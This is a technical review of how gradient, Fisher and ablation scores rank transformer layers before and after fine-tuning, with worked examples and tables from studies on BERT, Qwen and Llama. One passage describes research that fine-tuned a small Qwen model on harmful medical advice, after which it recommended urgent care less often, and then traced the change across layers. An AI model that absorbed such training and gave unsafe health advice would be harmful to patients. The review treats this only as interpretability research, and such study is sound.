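When the probability p of the correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The gradient norm shrinks 50-fold, and the empirical Fisher score, which squares it, shrinks 2,500-fold. Adding 4.6 to the head's bias for the correct label can cause this drop without changing any weights in the body.

If the gradient norms of z on three layers are 4, 3 and 1, the gradient norms of the loss are 2, 1.5 and 0.5 before this change and 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 after it. The layers' shares of the total stay at 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so a plot of shares would correctly show no change. A plot of raw norms would wrongly suggest that every layer had become unimportant.

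Shares can still change over a whole dataset, because the model's confidence may rise more on some examples than on others. Suppose the gradient norms of z on two layers are 4 and 1 for one sentence, and 1 and 4 for another. When p is 0.5 for both sentences, the two layers have equal average loss gradients. If p then rises to 0.99 for the first sentence but only to 0.6 for the second, the averages become 0.22 and 0.81, and the second layer's share rises from 50% to 79%. The share rises even though the gradients of z have not changed, because the harder sentence now has more weight in the average.

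Calculating the shares for each example and then averaging them avoids this problem when there are two labels. Another option is to differentiate z instead of the loss. Doubling the head's weights doubles the gradient of z on every layer, but this leaves the shares unchanged. However, shares must add up to one, so if one layer's score rises, the shares of the others fall even if their scores stay the same.

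### Subtracting scores

Once the scores are comparable, the simplest summary is a difference for each layer:

Δ_l = s_l(after) − s_l(before)

Subtracting raw importance scores can be misleading. If three layers score 4, 2 and 2 before fine-tuning and 2, 1 and 1 afterwards, the differences are −2, −1 and −1. The first layer appears to have lost the most, although each layer's share of the total is unchanged.

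In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) subtract the original model's importance scores from the fine-tuned model's, although they score words in the prompt rather than layers. They used LoRA to fine-tune an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, then computed integrated gradients from the prompt to the response. For one prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had the largest increase over the original model with all three random seeds used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's scores alone could not show whether its reliance on "headache" was new.

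With integrated gradients, the changes add up to a known total. By completeness, their sum is

[F_after(x) − F_after(x′)] − [F_before(x) − F_before(x′)]

where x′ is the baseline input. If fine-tuning raises the output from 1 to 3 on the real input and from 0 to 2 on the baseline, the sum is zero, even though the output on x has risen by 2. Checking the baseline's output in both models reveals this. Subtracting whole-state conductance gives the same total at every depth, so it cannot locate a change in any layer.

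Ciaperoni and colleagues call differences of this kind "primarily correlational" and propose further checks. One is to compare the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with a placebo model, trained with the same LoRA settings on correct advice. Without the placebo, a change in attributions might reflect fine-tuning on any medical text rather than the harmful advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered this rate significantly, but the placebo training did not.

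To find the layer responsible, they compared the two models' hidden states using CKA, the measure Billa also used, and found the largest difference at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's hidden state at that layer into the fine-tuned model raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while copying it at the third layer had no significant effect. This shows that the hidden states near the end of the model carry part of the change in behaviour, but not that the third-to-last layer caused the change, because its hidden state also contains what the earlier layers added. Copying a hidden state near the output replaces the contributions of almost every layer, so it should restore more of the original behaviour than copying one near the input. Copying only each layer's own contribution would test individual layers better.

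### Fisher rankings during fine-tuning on GLUE

Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on BERT and GLUE in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*. They wanted to know whether a gradient score could identify, before training, the few layers worth fine-tuning. They ranked the layers of BERT-base by Fisher score (the average squared gradient of the log-probability), using about 100 validation examples per task, and repeated the ranking after 2, 5, 8 and 10 epochs of fine-tuning.

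The rankings hardly changed on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. According to the appendix, they were identical at all five checkpoints on RTE, WNLI, CB, COPA and WSC. The last three are SuperGLUE tasks that test entailment, cause and effect, and what pronouns refer to, respectively. Lodha and colleagues conclude that the important layers can be selected before fine-tuning begins.

They then fine-tuned only the one to five highest-ranked layers. As a control, they also fine-tuned the lowest-ranked layer alone. These are their scores, multiplied by 100, for tasks on which the results varied:

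| Task | All layers | Top layer | Top five | Bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 42.2 | 57.1 | 20.8 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| MRPC | 84.6 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 68.4 |
| RTE | 62.0 | 55.2 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
| STS-B | 57.4 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| CB | 80.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 39.3 |
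| BoolQ | 70.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| WiC | 71.8 | 65.2 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| MultiRC | 69.5 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 65.8 |

Tuning the five highest-ranked layers came within five points of full fine-tuning on every task in the table except RTE and CB. This shows that a few layers are often enough, but not that the Fisher score chose the right ones. Comparing the highest-ranked layer with the lowest-ranked one is a better test of the score, because the number of trained layers stays the same. The highest-ranked layer did better on seven tasks, by more than 20 points on CoLA and CB. The lowest-ranked layer did better on the other five, by 4.8 points on QNLI and 6.1 on STS-B. On QNLI, QQP, RTE and BoolQ, the lowest-ranked layer alone also did slightly better than the five highest-ranked layers together. Some of these margins are tiny, such as the 1.5 points on RTE, which is about four validation pairs.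 Lodha and colleagues did not compare the ranking with randomly chosen layers.

The rankings for RTE and CB were perfectly stable, yet the top five layers fell furthest short on these two tasks. Stability is therefore not evidence that a ranking is useful, since any fixed order of the layers would be equally stable. Lodha and colleagues suggest that RTE, CB and COPA need reasoning that spans many layers, but they did not test this explanation.

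Limited training may explain part of the stability. The five tasks with identical rankings are also the five with the smallest validation sets of the 15 tested, from 56 examples for CB to 277 for RTE. RTE and WNLI also have the fewest training examples in GLUE. Rankings are less likely to change when the weights have received few updates. On WNLI, COPA and WSC, every version of the model had exactly the same accuracy, whether Lodha and colleagues tuned one layer or all of them. This would happen if each model gave every example the same label. The constant rankings on these three tasks are therefore weak evidence about how rankings behave in models that have learned their task.

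The appendix makes the amount of training less certain, because it describes using the full validation sets for both training and evaluation. Taken literally, this would mean that the model received only about 40 updates for CB and was scored on examples it had trained on. The wording may be imprecise, since 62% would be a surprisingly low score on RTE after ten epochs on the same 277 pairs.

The head problem also affects the scores at epoch 0. Lodha and colleagues' formula samples labels from the model's own predictions, so before training the scores depend on the task's sentences but not on their correct labels. If the head was new, as is usual for BERT, the first ranking reflects the pretrained body, the sentences and the head's random weights. A ranking that then stays the same through ten epochs may depend mainly on properties that fine-tuning hardly affects. One candidate is the residual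 architecture, which *CascadeFormer* (2026) gives as the reason gradient norms fell steadily from the first layer to the last in a standard transformer.

Lodha and colleagues also combined the values within each layer differently from the usual Fisher score. They took the Frobenius norm of the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a few very sensitive weights more influence on the ranking than a sum would. For example, two weights with entries of 3 and 1 score 3.16, while two with entries of 2 score 2.83, although both pairs add up to 4.

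The study supports the limited conclusion that Fisher rankings of BERT's layers can remain nearly constant during fine-tuning. It plots the rankings but does not report rank correlations or compare random seeds, so it does not show how much of the small change in rankings is noise.

### Gradients in base and instruction-tuned models

Decoders avoid the missing-head problem because the base model and its instruction-tuned version both predict the next token. In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) compared five such pairs, from Qwen2-1.5B to Gemma-2-9B. They computed the gradients each model would receive from 500 new training examples per dataset, without training on them. For each layer, they measured the gradients on the attention query, key, value and output matrices.

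Their score is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. For a gradient matrix with singular values of 3 and 4, the nuclear norm is 7, while the ordinary gradient norm is 5. The nuclear norm is larger when the same total squared gradient is spread over more directions, so the two norms can rank layers differently.

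Gradients followed similar trends across layers in base and instruction-tuned models. In both, detailed step-by-step solutions produced small gradients that varied little between layers, while answers without reasoning produced large, uneven ones. Instruction-tuned models had larger gradients than their base versions on short explanations and on encyclopaedia text, especially about obscure subjects. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such material is harder for instruction-tuned models to learn.

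The size of a next-token gradient also depends on how probable the correct token already is. Instruction tuning trains a model to produce a certain style of answer, so a terse explanation or encyclopaedia text may become less probable, which would enlarge the gradients throughout the model. Li and colleagues also gave each instruction-tuned model its official conversation template, as is normal when using these models, so the comparison changes both the weights and the text. Running both versions with and without the template would separate the two effects.

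Their figures for Qwen2-1.5B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, show how much scale can affect such comparisons. Li and colleagues measured the average difference between neighbouring layers' norms, here for the value matrices:

| Training text | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.29 | 16.12 | 3.94 | 17.32 |
| Short reasoning | 5.08 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
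| Detailed reasoning | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Over all layers, the differences are 27 times as large without reasoning as with detailed reasoning. Much of this is a change in scale. Without reasoning, the differences among the early layers are 9.5 times as large as those among the last layers, compared with 3.5 times as large with detailed reasoning. The shape of the profile therefore changes too, but much less than the overall size of the differences.

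A follow-up study suggests that the model itself strongly influences that shape. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) computed layer-wise gradients for nine pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each source of instructions, they compared the 200 best and 200 worst examples by several measures of data quality. Poor examples usually produced larger gradients. By one measure, for example, the average nuclear norm for the key matrices in Qwen2.5-7B was 6.1 with the worst examples and 1.3 with the best. But within each model, the curve across layers kept almost the same shape regardless of data quality. The curves were also similar across model sizes in the same family, but differed greatly between families.

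This makes it plausible that a fine-tuned copy, whose weights are still close to the original, would have a similar profile. But the 2025 study computed gradients only on pretrained models, so it did not test this. If the profile's shape depends mainly on the model's family, a high correlation between profiles before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence about the task. A more informative test would be whether this correlation is higher than the one between two copies fine-tuned on unrelated data.

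### Layers that stay critical after post-training

Ablation studies, which measure reliance on a layer rather than gradients, have also found stable patterns, in larger models and after more extensive training. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

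Nepal and colleagues removed each layer in turn by setting all its attention and feed-forward weights to zero, then measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Among the middle and later layers, removing layer 23 caused the largest drop in Qwen, and removing layer 15 or 18 caused the largest drops in Llama. The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, and removing them could reduce accuracy by 60 to 80%. The pattern also held across five levels of difficulty. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, so the loss of accuracy was not a general failure to produce text. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, did cause such a failure.

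On factual questions, no single layer stood out, and the largest drops were between 10 and 30%. Answer length may explain part of the contrast. If removing a layer left each step of a 50-step solution 98% reliable, only 36% of the solutions would be entirely correct. A short factual answer has fewer steps that could go wrong.

This is good evidence that post-training does not have to change which layers a model relies on most for mathematics. The models are compared on the same output, accuracy, and the comparison needs no new head. However, it concerns the most prominent layers, and Nepal and colleagues give no rank correlation for the full profile, so the remaining layers could change rank without affecting their conclusion. The result also does not imply that the gradient profile peaks at the same layers, because a layer that the model needs can have a small gradient.

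In 2025, Shi and colleagues studied alignment training with a third kind of score. According to Abbes and colleagues, the method learns a binary mask that marks each layer as significant or not, and the masks for different alignment datasets overlapped heavily. This shows stability across datasets under one method, but it does not compare a model before and after training. Abbes and colleagues also say that the score used in each of the two studies is stable, but that different scores can select different layers.

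### Changing weights within stable layers

The clearest contrary evidence is about individual weights. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* tracks a running average of squared gradients during fine-tuning. Every 500 steps, it selects the 1% of weights to protect, using scores rescaled within each layer. On Llama-3-8B, the selected set gradually became less similar to the initial one.

The paper measures this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of equal size with overlap J, the fraction of the first set that remains in the second is 2J / (1 + J). The last column below uses this formula.

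| Training completed | Jaccard overlap with initial set | Initial weights still selected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.3% | 88% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 77% |
| 75% | 51.4% | 68% |
| 100% | 44.7% | 62% |

The final overlap of 44.7% means that about 38% of the initial weights were replaced, not more than half as the paper states. This is still a large change, and it was greater near the output. On average, 41.2% of the selections changed in layers 25 to 32, compared with 12.3% in layers 1 to 8.

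Two features of the experiment probably increased the turnover. The model trained on mathematics, programming, logic, instructions and dialogue in sequence, so the data changed during the run, unlike in an ordinary GLUE experiment. Some weights close to the 1% threshold would also enter or leave the set through noise alone. Comparing sets from different batches at the same step would show how many, but the paper does not report this comparison.

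The scores remained informative throughout training. A test made small random changes to individual weights and measured the effect on the loss for an earlier task. The rank correlation between this effect and the gradient score was 0.68 early in training and 0.69 late. With the same rescaling within layers, updating the selection modestly raised the average score on a ten-point scale, from 7.82 to 7.98 for Llama-3-8B and from 8.36 to 8.57 for Gemma-2-9B.

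These results are compatible with a stable layer ranking. Suppose one layer has four weights with squared gradients of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the first layer's values become 1, 9, 1 and 1, its most important weight has changed, but the layers' sums are still 12 and 6. Conversely, tripling every value in the second layer would raise its sum to 18 and reverse the layer ranking without changing the order of the weights within either layer. The rescaling within layers removes this second kind of change, so *Parameter Importance is Not Static* cannot show whether the layer ranking changed.

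*ADEPT* (2025) reports that layer-level and weight-level importance were closely aligned in four language models, with the highest values mostly in the lower layers. The paper describes this agreement as expected because both scores estimate the effect of setting something to zero. The result locates important weights at one point in time, so it does not show that the same weights remain important during training.

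Individual attention heads can also change. A new head could take over the function of another head in the same layer without changing the layer's total score. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG, the path-averaged version of edge attribution patching, to study heads that emerge during post-training. It checks the selected connections by ablating all the others.

Even slow changes in the layer ranking may matter when choosing which layers to train, since *GRASS* did no better on average than random selection when it kept its initial scores. Lodha and colleagues tracked layer rankings and *Parameter Importance is Not Static* tracked individual weights, but neither reported both. Recording both in the same runs, with several random seeds, would show how often individual weights change rank while the layer ranking stays the same.

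## Layers a model relies on and layers that fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned model can rely heavily on layers that fine-tuning barely changed and have little need for some that changed substantially. Ablation measures reliance, and comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning measures change. Gradient scores measure something different from both, but in the most direct comparison so far, on pretrained Qwen and Llama models, they agreed better with reliance than with change.

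### Two definitions and a simple case

Abbes and colleagues measure reliance with their ablation score, the increase in loss from bypassing a layer. For the amount of change, they use the length of the layer's weight update:

change = ‖ΔW_l‖ = √(Σ Δw²)

Here ΔW_l is the layer's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Under LoRA, this difference is the learned correction BA. The paper calls these two quantities Necessity and Plasticity. The formula for change doesn't include the model's output or loss, so a large update may have little effect on what the model does.

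A network with one number as its hidden state shows how the two can diverge. Let

h1 = h0 + w1 · h0

h2 = h1 + w2 · h1

With an input of 1, the output is (1 + w1)(1 + w2). If pretraining ends with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, the output matches its target of 3. Bypassing layer 1 lowers the output to 1 and raises the squared error by 4, while bypassing layer 2 has no effect. Plain gradient descent then fine-tunes the network towards a target of 3.6. At the start, the output's derivative is 1 with respect to w1 and 3 with respect to w2, so w2 moves about three times as far as w1.

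| Layer | Reliance before | Change in weight | Reliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Layer 2 changes more, but the network still relies far more on layer 1. The same layers can therefore stay critical for mathematics after post-training, as Nepal and colleagues found, even if other layers change a lot.

In this example, the layer with the larger gradient also changes more, but in large transformers the opposite is more common.

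### Early studies of BERT

Between 2019 and 2021, four studies examined where fine-tuning changes BERT. They measured attention, hidden states or the information a classifier could extract from them, and none measured gradient attribution.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. They concluded that these layers encode the features responsible for the gain in accuracy, but a change in attention does not show this.

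Kovaleva and colleagues also ran an early test of how much a model relies on a layer, replacing all the learned attention weights in that layer with equal weights. This is milder than bypassing the layer, because the feed-forward part still works and information still moves between tokens. Accuracy sometimes improved, and disabling the first layer's attention raised RTE accuracy by 3.2 points, or about nine validation pairs.

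Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity between every pair in each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning left the tokens' similarities to one another unchanged, apart from a possible difference in scale. On Wikipedia sentences, the correlation for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, had little effect up to layer 7, while fine-tuning on grammatical parsing changed the hidden states from layer 4 or 5. The changes were larger on text from the fine-tuning dataset than on Wikipedia.

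They then froze the lower layers during training to find out how many layers had to change. On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly until the frozen part reached the last two layers. The similarity scores, by contrast, measure how much layers change when they are not frozen.

Merchant and colleagues suggested that vanishing gradients might partly explain why the top layers changed most. Later work makes this less likely, because Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size on step size, and BERT's later hidden states still changed more than its earlier ones in Billa's control experiment with equal step sizes.

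The other two studies used probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from the hidden states. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested whether a probe could detect two swapped words in a sentence. Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered the probe's accuracy on BERT's marker token by an average of 1.0 point up to layer 6 and 4.6 points in layers 7 to 12.

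The corresponding drops in ALBERT were 1.9 and 5.2 points. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning changes the weights of all 12 layers by the same amount. Larger weight updates in the upper layers therefore cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that each hidden state also reflects the changes in all the layers below it.

Mosbach and colleagues also restored pretrained layers in fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models, starting with the last layer. They found that changes in the last layers caused most of the decline in the models' ability to predict masked words. Replacing weights gives better evidence about individual layers than comparing hidden states does. However, the experiment measured the loss of an old ability, so it doesn't show which layers produced the new one.

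In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) probed models for parts of speech and other grammatical information after fine-tuning on six GLUE tasks. BERT mostly kept this information up to layer 9. RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model of similar size, began to lose it around layer 5. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi also removed either the top six or the bottom six layers from each 12-layer model. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI, in that order.

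| Model | Top six removed | Bottom six removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.1, 2.8, 3.5 | 4.3, 5.6, 7.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.2, 2.0, 1.7 | 8.5, 24.8, 28.0 |
| XLNet | 1.7, 2.5, 2.4 | 6.4, 17.9, 7.4 |

Removing the bottom layers did more harm in all nine cases, even though the top layers tended to change more during fine-tuning. This is an early sign that a model can rely more on its bottom layers while fine-tuning changes its top layers more. But the shortened models were almost certainly fine-tuned after the layers were removed, as in the pruning method that Durrani and colleagues followed. If so, the drops in performance measure what further training could not recover, rather than how much the original models relied on the missing layers.

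### Reliance and update size in larger models

In September 2026, Abbes and colleagues compared how much ten pretrained transformers rely on each layer with how much fine-tuning changes it. Their ten tasks covered programming, mathematics, reading, factual knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but included none from GLUE. For each task, they ranked a model's layers twice, once by how much the loss increased when a layer was bypassed and once by the size of its LoRA update. They then averaged the rank correlation between the two rankings over the tasks. The last column of the table below uses updates from full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

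| Model | Reliance and LoRA update | Without the first layer | Reliance and full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.10 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
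| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.05 | not run |

The correlation is negative in all eight models with up to 14 billion parameters and close to zero in the two larger ones. It is positive, between 0.22 and 0.28, in four Mamba models, which process text with a recurrent state instead of attention.

The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. With 28 layers, two random orderings give |ρ| ≥ 0.37 about one time in twenty, so a ρ of −0.25 on a single task could easily arise by chance. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the noise, but less than averaging ten independent measurements would, because the rankings for different tasks come from the same model. All eight correlations have the same sign, which is better evidence, although they aren't fully independent either because models within each family are closely related.

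Leaving out the first layer moved the correlation closer to zero in seven of the eight smaller models but did not reverse its sign in any of them. This check was needed because the first layer could have produced the whole pattern. In Qwen3-1.7B, it accounts for 94% of the total loss increase summed over bypassing each layer. Rank correlation limits the influence of such a large value because it uses only the order of the layers.

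Full fine-tuning ruled out the possibility that the result depends on where LoRA can easily make changes. LoRA and full fine-tuning ranked the layers very similarly in Qwen3-0.6B, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but agreed only moderately in Qwen3-14B, at 0.39. Even so, the correlation between how much a layer changed and how much the model relied on it stayed negative in all eight models. Dividing each update by the size of the layer's original weights did not change this conclusion.

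Abbes and colleagues found a less consistent correlation when they compared the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.58 for the attention parts and −0.27 for the feed-forward parts. In Qwen3-8B, it was −0.07 and 0.15. The negative relationship in Qwen3-8B may therefore depend on treating each layer as a single unit.

The profiles show where the negative correlations come from. In Qwen3-8B, the largest LoRA updates are usually in the last eight of the 36 layers, while the model relies far more on the first layer than on any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-reliance layers typically include two in the middle and the last one, as well as the first three.

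Abbes and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlations in the largest models to a second group of large updates in the early layers. This explanation fits Qwen3-32B, where layers near both ends change most. It is less convincing for Llama-3.1-70B, whose largest updates are mostly near the output, although training on mathematics also changed some earlier layers. The researchers make no prediction for models above 70 billion parameters.

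### Gradient scores and update size

Abbes and colleagues also scored each layer by its gradient norm in the pretrained model, computed for each example and then averaged. Across the transformers, these scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.47 with reliance and −0.66 with the size of the LoRA update. Layers with larger gradients before fine-tuning therefore tended to be the ones the model relied on more, and they tended to change less when all the layers were fine-tuned.

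A correlation of 0.47 leaves many exceptions, and part of it may reflect depth alone. Gradient norms often fall from the first layer to the last, partly because of the product of Jacobians over later layers. Reliance also tends to be higher in early layers, while updates tend to be larger in late ones. Any score that falls with depth would therefore tend to correlate positively with reliance and negatively with update size, even if it were otherwise unrelated to both. A stronger test would remove the depth trend from all three profiles or compare only layers at similar depths.

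Activation norm, the size of a layer's activations, shows the same pattern, with correlations of 0.84 with update size and −0.35 with reliance. Activations often grow with depth in pre-norm models, which could explain both figures. Abbes and colleagues instead suggest that scores computed on the pretrained model tend to follow reliance, while scores that use information from fine-tuning tend to follow change. Activation norm does not fit this explanation well, because they describe it as needing no training.

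Fisher scores showed a similar pattern in two transformers, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B. Layers with high Fisher scores caused larger losses when bypassed and received smaller LoRA updates. But the Fisher score used here is an empirical one, the average squared norm of the loss gradient, so it is closely related to the gradient-norm score. If the norm varied little between examples, the two scores would rank the layers almost identically. The Fisher result is therefore not independent confirmation of the pattern.

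### How a large gradient can lead to a small update

The explanation that Abbes and colleagues propose is curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves. If a weight θ has gradient g and curvature c, and the loss is exactly quadratic, the minimum is at a distance of g/c. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by

−gθ + ½cθ²

High curvature therefore shortens the distance that training has to move the weight, but increases the cost of removing it. Consider two layers that each have a single weight of 1:

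| Layer | Gradient | Curvature | Distance to the minimum | Loss increase if zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Layer A has four times the gradient of layer B but changes only a fifth as much during fine-tuning. Removing layer A also harms the model more. In the first example, by contrast, the layer with the larger gradient changed more, so the definitions alone do not determine whether gradient scores will match reliance or change.

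Conflicting gradients from different examples could produce the same pattern. They raise a score that averages the norms of individual examples' gradients, but they largely cancel in the updates. An early layer with large, inconsistent gradients could therefore score highly even though its weights barely change. Comparing the average norm with the norm of the average gradient would show how much the gradients cancel.

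Abbes and colleagues present the Fisher measurements only as supporting evidence and say that none of their main claims depends on them. They acknowledge that a Fisher score built from squared derivatives with respect to individual weights ignores interactions between weights and depends on the weights' scale, as Kim also showed for gradient norms by rescaling attention heads. They also acknowledge that their theory relies on simplifying assumptions.

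Those assumptions do much of the work. For a model with L layers, the theory guarantees that the first half of the model holds at least this share of the total reliance:

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)

Here κ is how many times larger the first layer's contribution is than those of the other layers, and β is an upper limit on the size of each layer's Jacobian. With 28 layers, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed share is only about 2%. The theory also assumes, rather than derives, that the conditions for large updates hold mostly in the second half of the model. To predict a negative rank correlation, it needs a further assumption about the shapes of the two profiles. The measured correlations are therefore much stronger evidence than the theory.

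### Are high-gradient layers the right ones to tune?

Liu and Litman argue for tuning the layers with the largest gradient norms partly because they expect those layers to receive large weight updates. The correlation of −0.66 is evidence against this expectation, at least for gradients measured before training. It is less decisive for their method, because the method recalculates the norms at every step and can follow changes during training.

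*AdaGradSelect* (2025) trains only high-gradient layers, so only those layers receive updates. It reports that the first few layers received the largest share, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the later layers tend to change most. It also found that training only two blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B performed about as well as training the whole model, so fine-tuning can still work when the selected layers differ greatly from those that usually change most.

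*Aletheia* describes low-gradient layers as "pass-through" blocks that contribute little to the task. The positive correlation between gradient norm and reliance gives this limited support. However, gradient norm correlates negatively with update size, so freezing the low-gradient half may exclude many of the layers that would otherwise change most. That could be one reason the method's held-out loss stayed higher than that of LoRA applied to every layer, even with extra training.

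The size of a layer's update doesn't show whether that layer is a good choice for tuning, so Abbes and colleagues tested the choice of layers directly on two models. For each score, they trained LoRA on only the six highest-scoring layers, then separately on the six lowest-scoring. They compared the results on seven tasks, mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). The table gives the number of tasks on which the high-scoring layers did better, followed by their average perplexity advantage.

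| Layers chosen by | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 5 of 7, 1.60 | 4 of 7, 1.30 |
| Reliance | 3 of 7, 0.77 | 4 of 7, 1.27 |
| Size of LoRA update | 4 of 7, −1.36 | 3 of 7, −1.47 |

Training high-gradient layers gave clearly lower perplexity on average than training low-gradient ones. Training the layers that fine-tuning normally changes most gave higher average perplexity than training those it changes least. A large update is therefore not a reliable sign that training should concentrate on a layer.

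The advantage of high-gradient layers is uncertain, because these results come from one random seed and a random ranking also came out ahead in four of the seven comparisons on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, that random ranking had an average perplexity disadvantage of 0.75, so the average can move that far even when the ranking contains no useful information about the layers. The results for multiple-choice accuracy were also less favourable. Tuning high-gradient layers instead of low-gradient ones lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Qwen3-8B and raised it by 4.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

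The best layers to train also depended on the task. In Qwen3-8B, training the most-changed layers gave a perplexity of 1.13 on a programming task, compared with 1.41 for the least-changed layers. On a test of physical common sense, the most-changed layers did worse, with a perplexity of 9.80 compared with 4.46. A rule that always selects the highest-scoring layers, whichever score it uses, does not account for this variation.

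These experiments fit the narrower rationale that *GRASS* gives for its gradient score. That rationale does not require high-gradient layers to change most in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Forgetting after a second task

Concentrating training in the layers that fine-tuning changes most can also make a model forget more. Abbes and colleagues chose layers by the size of their LoRA updates on one task, trained only those layers on that task, and then trained the same layers on a second task. They measured forgetting by dividing the model's perplexity on the first task after the second round of training by its perplexity on that task before that round.

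Across five transformers, the average ratio was 3.24 for the most-changed layers and 2.33 for the least-changed. The proposed explanation is that both tasks make large changes to the same few late layers, so the second task partly overwrites the first. In the Mamba models, the choice of layers made no significant difference.

The most-changed layers also learned the first task better, with a perplexity of 1.71 compared with 2.00 for the least-changed layers, so they had more to forget. Abbes and colleagues argue that this advantage is too small to explain the gap in forgetting. Their results for individual models make the practical consequence less clear. Each cell below gives the value for the most-changed layers, then the least-changed layers. The last column multiplies the two averages, so it only approximates the final perplexity.

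| Model | Perplexity before second task | Forgetting ratio | Approximate perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.01, 2.22 | 2.67, 2.19 | 5.4, 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.80, 2.05 | 2.86, 2.57 | 5.1, 5.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.87, 2.24 | 6.83, 2.67 | 12.8, 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.52, 1.98 | 2.66, 2.22 | 4.0, 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.39, 1.55 | 2.85, 2.18 | 4.0, 3.4 |

Training the most-changed layers gives a higher forgetting ratio in every model, but Qwen3-0.6B accounts for much of the average gap. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, training these layers appears to give slightly lower final perplexity on the first task, because perplexity started lower. Greater forgetting relative to what the model had learned therefore did not always leave it worse at the first task.

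Abbes and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which trains all the layers but penalises changes to weights with high Fisher scores. In both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B, it caused more forgetting than training only the least-changed layers. One possible reason is that the penalty is strongest in layers that would have changed little anyway, and weaker in the late layers where the two tasks interfere. The experiment used only two tasks in sequence and fixed LoRA settings, and Abbes and colleagues caution that longer sequences or different settings could change even the ranking of the methods.

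## Whether depth profiles carry over from one task to another

If SST-2 and QNLI gave BERT the same depth profile, it would be tempting to choose layers for QNLI from a ranking computed on SST-2, or to expect training on one task to help with the other. That reasoning runs together three separate claims:

- Similarity: the two tasks have similar profiles under the same score.
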